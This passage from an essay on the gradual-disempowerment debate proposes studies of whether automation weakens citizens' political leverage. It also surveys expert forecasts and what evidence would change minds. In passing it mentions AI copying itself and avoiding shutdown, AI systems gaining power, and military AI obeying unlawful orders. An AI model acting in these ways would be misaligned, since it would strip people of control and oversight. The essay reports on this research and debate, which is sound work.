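**Sample.** Researchers would need about 7,600 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5 percent significance level. These would be divided evenly between popular and unpopular proposals, exposed and less exposed cities, and the two periods. Decisions by the same council tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information, which could double the number needed to about 15,000. With 20 proposals per city in each period, that would mean roughly 375 cities. The surveys would be the main expense, although statistical methods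 that combine surveys with census data can estimate a city's opinions from fairly few interviews.

It would count against the worried view if the exposed cities had lost many more jobs but their gap had not narrowed. The margin of error would be about 7 points, so this result would rule out a narrowing of 10 points but not one of 5. A narrowing of 10 points, mainly on proposals that employers opposed, would count against the skeptical view. If the gap had narrowed just as much on library hours, a distracted or overworked council would be a more likely explanation than workers' lost leverage.

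Researchers could run a version of this test on past data much sooner. Factory robots and Chinese imports eliminated many more jobs in some parts of the United States than in others, so researchers could check whether local governments in the hardest-hit places became less responsive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Robots and Jobs* that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Smaller projects could help too. *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists work he would like others to do and suggests that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on much of it in 10 to 20 hours.

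Other changes in American politics would complicate any of these studies. Metaculus and the watchdog group Bright Line Watch built the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, which collects forecasts of events such as officials defying court orders. A government that ignored judges might also ignore voters, whether or not AI had taken their jobs. Comparing cities within one country helps, because a national crisis affects both exposed and less exposed cities, though not necessarily equally.

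### What partial automation can't show

All six tests would take place in societies that still need most of their people. A city that has lost a fifth of its jobs is still in a country where most adults work, pay taxes and could serve in the army. Those workers may protect the city's unemployed residents, as they may protect pensioners. If the unemployed kept their influence, that would not show that people would keep it if nobody had a job.

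Extrapolating from a partial loss of leverage to a complete one magnifies measurement error. Suppose a study finds that people who have lost a fifth of their economic leverage still have checks at 92 percent of their original strength, relative to how much they want to resist. If strength declines in a straight line, as the earlier model assumes, the surviving share after a complete loss would be 60 percent. But a 5-point margin of error in the study would become five times as large at a complete loss, so the surviving share could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent.

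Even the low end of that range would prevent complete disempowerment in the earlier example, where any share above 26 percent was enough. But nobody knows whether the decline would follow a straight line. Officials might respect voters out of habit for years after they had stopped needing them, until one government ignored an election and faced no consequences. Early results would then be falsely reassuring. They could also be too alarming, if people lost the weakest parts of their leverage first and kept a durable core of legal rights.

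Some disagreements don't depend on this extrapolation. Within a few years, evidence could show how fast businesses replace people, whether angry citizens organize, whether AI helps citizens more than their opponents, and whether human overseers use their power to refuse. Oil states and the end of conscription already provide some evidence about governments that came to need people less.

Other disagreements are almost entirely about a world that doesn't exist yet. They include whether property rights would survive if owners could no longer defend them, whether pensioners have power of their own or depend on workers for it, and whether a government with automated police would still leave office after losing an election. Tests of military AI could show whether it refuses unlawful orders, but not whether a government determined to stay in power would buy AI that does.

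People who might otherwise agree also differ on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of AI having severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, 40 percent and 30 percent. Someone who expects four more centuries of human control could accept every premise of the dependence argument and still see no reason to hurry.

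### What would change their minds?

The skeptics in that study generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their views. The worried participants said they would be somewhat less worried if several years passed without AI showing certain dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, so each has a reason to publish its predictions before a study begins.

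The dependence argument has six premises. Skeptics of long arguments can point out that if each premise were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only 26 percent. The worried participants thought humanity's survival was the outcome that required many things to go right, some of which seemed unlikely, and they put this point first when summarizing their position. The checks can also depend on many things going right, since an angry public still has to organize, win elections, pass laws and get them enforced.

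The critic who debated *Position* online set a fairly clear standard by asking for one plausible story in which AI systems end up with power while the three conditions on honesty, AI rights and war still hold. Evidence that any of those conditions was failing would also weaken the critic's case. The easiest failure to observe would be a government letting AI systems own property.

The worried side has been less specific about what would reassure it. Drago and Laine's warning sign, a large rise in company taxes as a share of government revenue, would show only that the state needed workers' taxes less. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no conclusive account of how people would eventually lose even a small income. He called his own analysis amateur and hoped to provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing a better one. He named no election result, court ruling or statistic that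 would change his mind.

Part of his pessimism also comes from what he values. He counts a future as doomed if competition replaces humanity with more successful beings, even fairly interesting ones. He says his estimate of doom would fall from 70 or 80 percent to 5 or 10 percent if he thought such a future was good. Barnett, who defends a peaceful decline of human power, could agree with him about every strike, law and election and still disagree about whether to worry.
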